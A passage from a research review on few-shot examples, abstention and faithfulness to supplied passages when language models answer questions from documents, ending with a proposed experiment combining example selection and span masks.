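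The researchers started without examples and added three in turn. The first two had answers in the report, one in the detailed findings and the other in the summary. The third was a near miss. Its question was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The scores are averages over the 13 models, and a correct refusal counts as 1.

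| Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.692 |
| One answerable | 0.698 |
| Two answerable | 0.706 |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 0.693 |

The two answerable examples raised F1 very slightly in 10 of the 13 models. The improvement came from better quotations under some scoring methods but not others. The choice of model mattered much more, since scores without examples ranged from 0.588 to 0.748.

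Adding the unanswerable example made 12 models decline more of the questions that did have answers. Altogether, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered without the example, and three quarters of those lost answers had a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.5 against the reference. The models also gave a net 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions, but most of that drop came from one model. The quotations did not improve. Llama 2 showed the same tradeoff in 2023, on a larger scale.

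The third example always came last, so its position may have contributed to the effect. Every question had the same examples, so the study didn't test whether choosing them for each question would have helped. It does suggest that examples are needed for less than they were in 2023. The prompt already described the task precisely, and most of the models returned their answers through a fixed set of fields, so the examples no longer had to show them how short an answer should be.

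Sinha and McDonald got a better result by keeping a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. With this filter and no examples in the prompt, the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered fell by four percentage points, with no detectable change in F1, but the method requires running 12 more models.

In a 2023 test by Schuster and colleagues, similar examples beat random ones. This is still the best evidence on quoted text for choosing examples question by question. The 2026 gains in relation extraction suggest that selection can still help small models with a related task. It is not yet known whether selection helps the strongest current models answer from documents.

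### Rules and evidence inside the model

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) offers a partial explanation of why examples might change the form of an answer more than its facts. The researchers separated the prompt's rules for answering from its evidence, then blocked the direct influence of one part at a time on the tokens that three small open models generated.

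Without the influence of the rules, the models kept to the required format in at most 4.8% of cases, down from 100%. They also chose the item specified by the rules less often, with Qwen2.5-7B's rate falling from 57.1% to 18.1%. Without the influence of the evidence, the models kept the facts in only 10% to 17% of previously grounded answers.

Strengthening the influence of the evidence could also correct errors. The researchers took real cases in which a model had invented a fact and let the models continue the text from just before the error. The models gave the supported fact 28.8% of the time, which rose to 57.5% when the researchers multiplied the evidence's contribution by four.

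If solved examples act like rules, they should mainly affect the format and what the model selects, which fits the radiology results fairly well. Chen and colleagues' results are also a reason to expect limited gains from examples, but they don't test this, because the study didn't vary the examples or measure abstention.

### From the prompt into training

Counterfactual cases can also be used in a model's training, where they take up no space in the prompt. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 questions with passages, some of which contradicted common knowledge, and rewarded models for answering from the passage. The average score of Llama 3 8B across 11 tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3. Replacing the counterfactual cases with factual ones lowered exact match on short answers from 67.7% to 62.6%, a much smaller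 difference than counterfactual cases made in the prompts of 2023.

In the same paper, GPT-4o scored 96.3% on a set of common-knowledge questions without a passage, but only 47.5% when it had to follow a passage that contradicted common knowledge. The problem therefore remained worth working on.

### What examples cost

Someone has to write or check the examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing five examples for each question from collections of 100 to 300. Once a collection exists, a program can make counterfactual examples by swapping the names, but measuring how useful examples are takes far more computation. For the test on sexist comments, Hashimoto and colleagues tried ten examples on each of 3,398 solved cases, which means about 34,000 runs of the language model, plus another 3,398 without examples.

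Examples for document questions also make prompts long. Three complete examples with documents as long as the largest in the FACTS test would add almost 100,000 tokens. A fixed set can take less computation than its length suggests, because the software can process it once and reuse the result. Choosing new examples for every question prevents this reuse.

Examples chosen for one type of question may not suit another. The effect was small in STOC-TOT's test of comparison and bridge examples, but some types need separate attention. In the tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, models cited least on yes-or-no questions, often answering directly without a source. An example question about a date wouldn't show them what to quote in support of a "no".

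No choice of examples or wording guarantees that a model will answer from the supplied passage. Even with counterfactual examples and the best wording, 2.8% of GPT-3.5's answers on the altered passages (about 78 of 2,773) contained the memorised answer. Instructions to abstain can also fail. In Setiawan's tests with planted errors, models answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, and asking them to reason first made little difference.

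### Better examples and a mask together

A mask could remove many of those 78 answers, since "Lady Gaga" no longer appears in a passage about Bosco. A good example could then help the model choose among the names that remain. Using both might therefore work better than using either alone, or a mask might make good examples less necessary, because it enforces the exact copying they encourage.

None of these studies, or the studies of masks discussed earlier, varies both the choice of examples and a mask built from documents. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, but they used a letter puzzle without documents. Schuster and colleagues varied only the examples, Signé and colleagues varied only the mask, and the GopherCite study didn't vary the examples separately.

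Four conditions would be enough for a first test: random or selected examples, each with and without a span constraint, on the same model and questions. Schuster and colleagues' collection would suit this test because example selection and the mask have already been tried on it separately.
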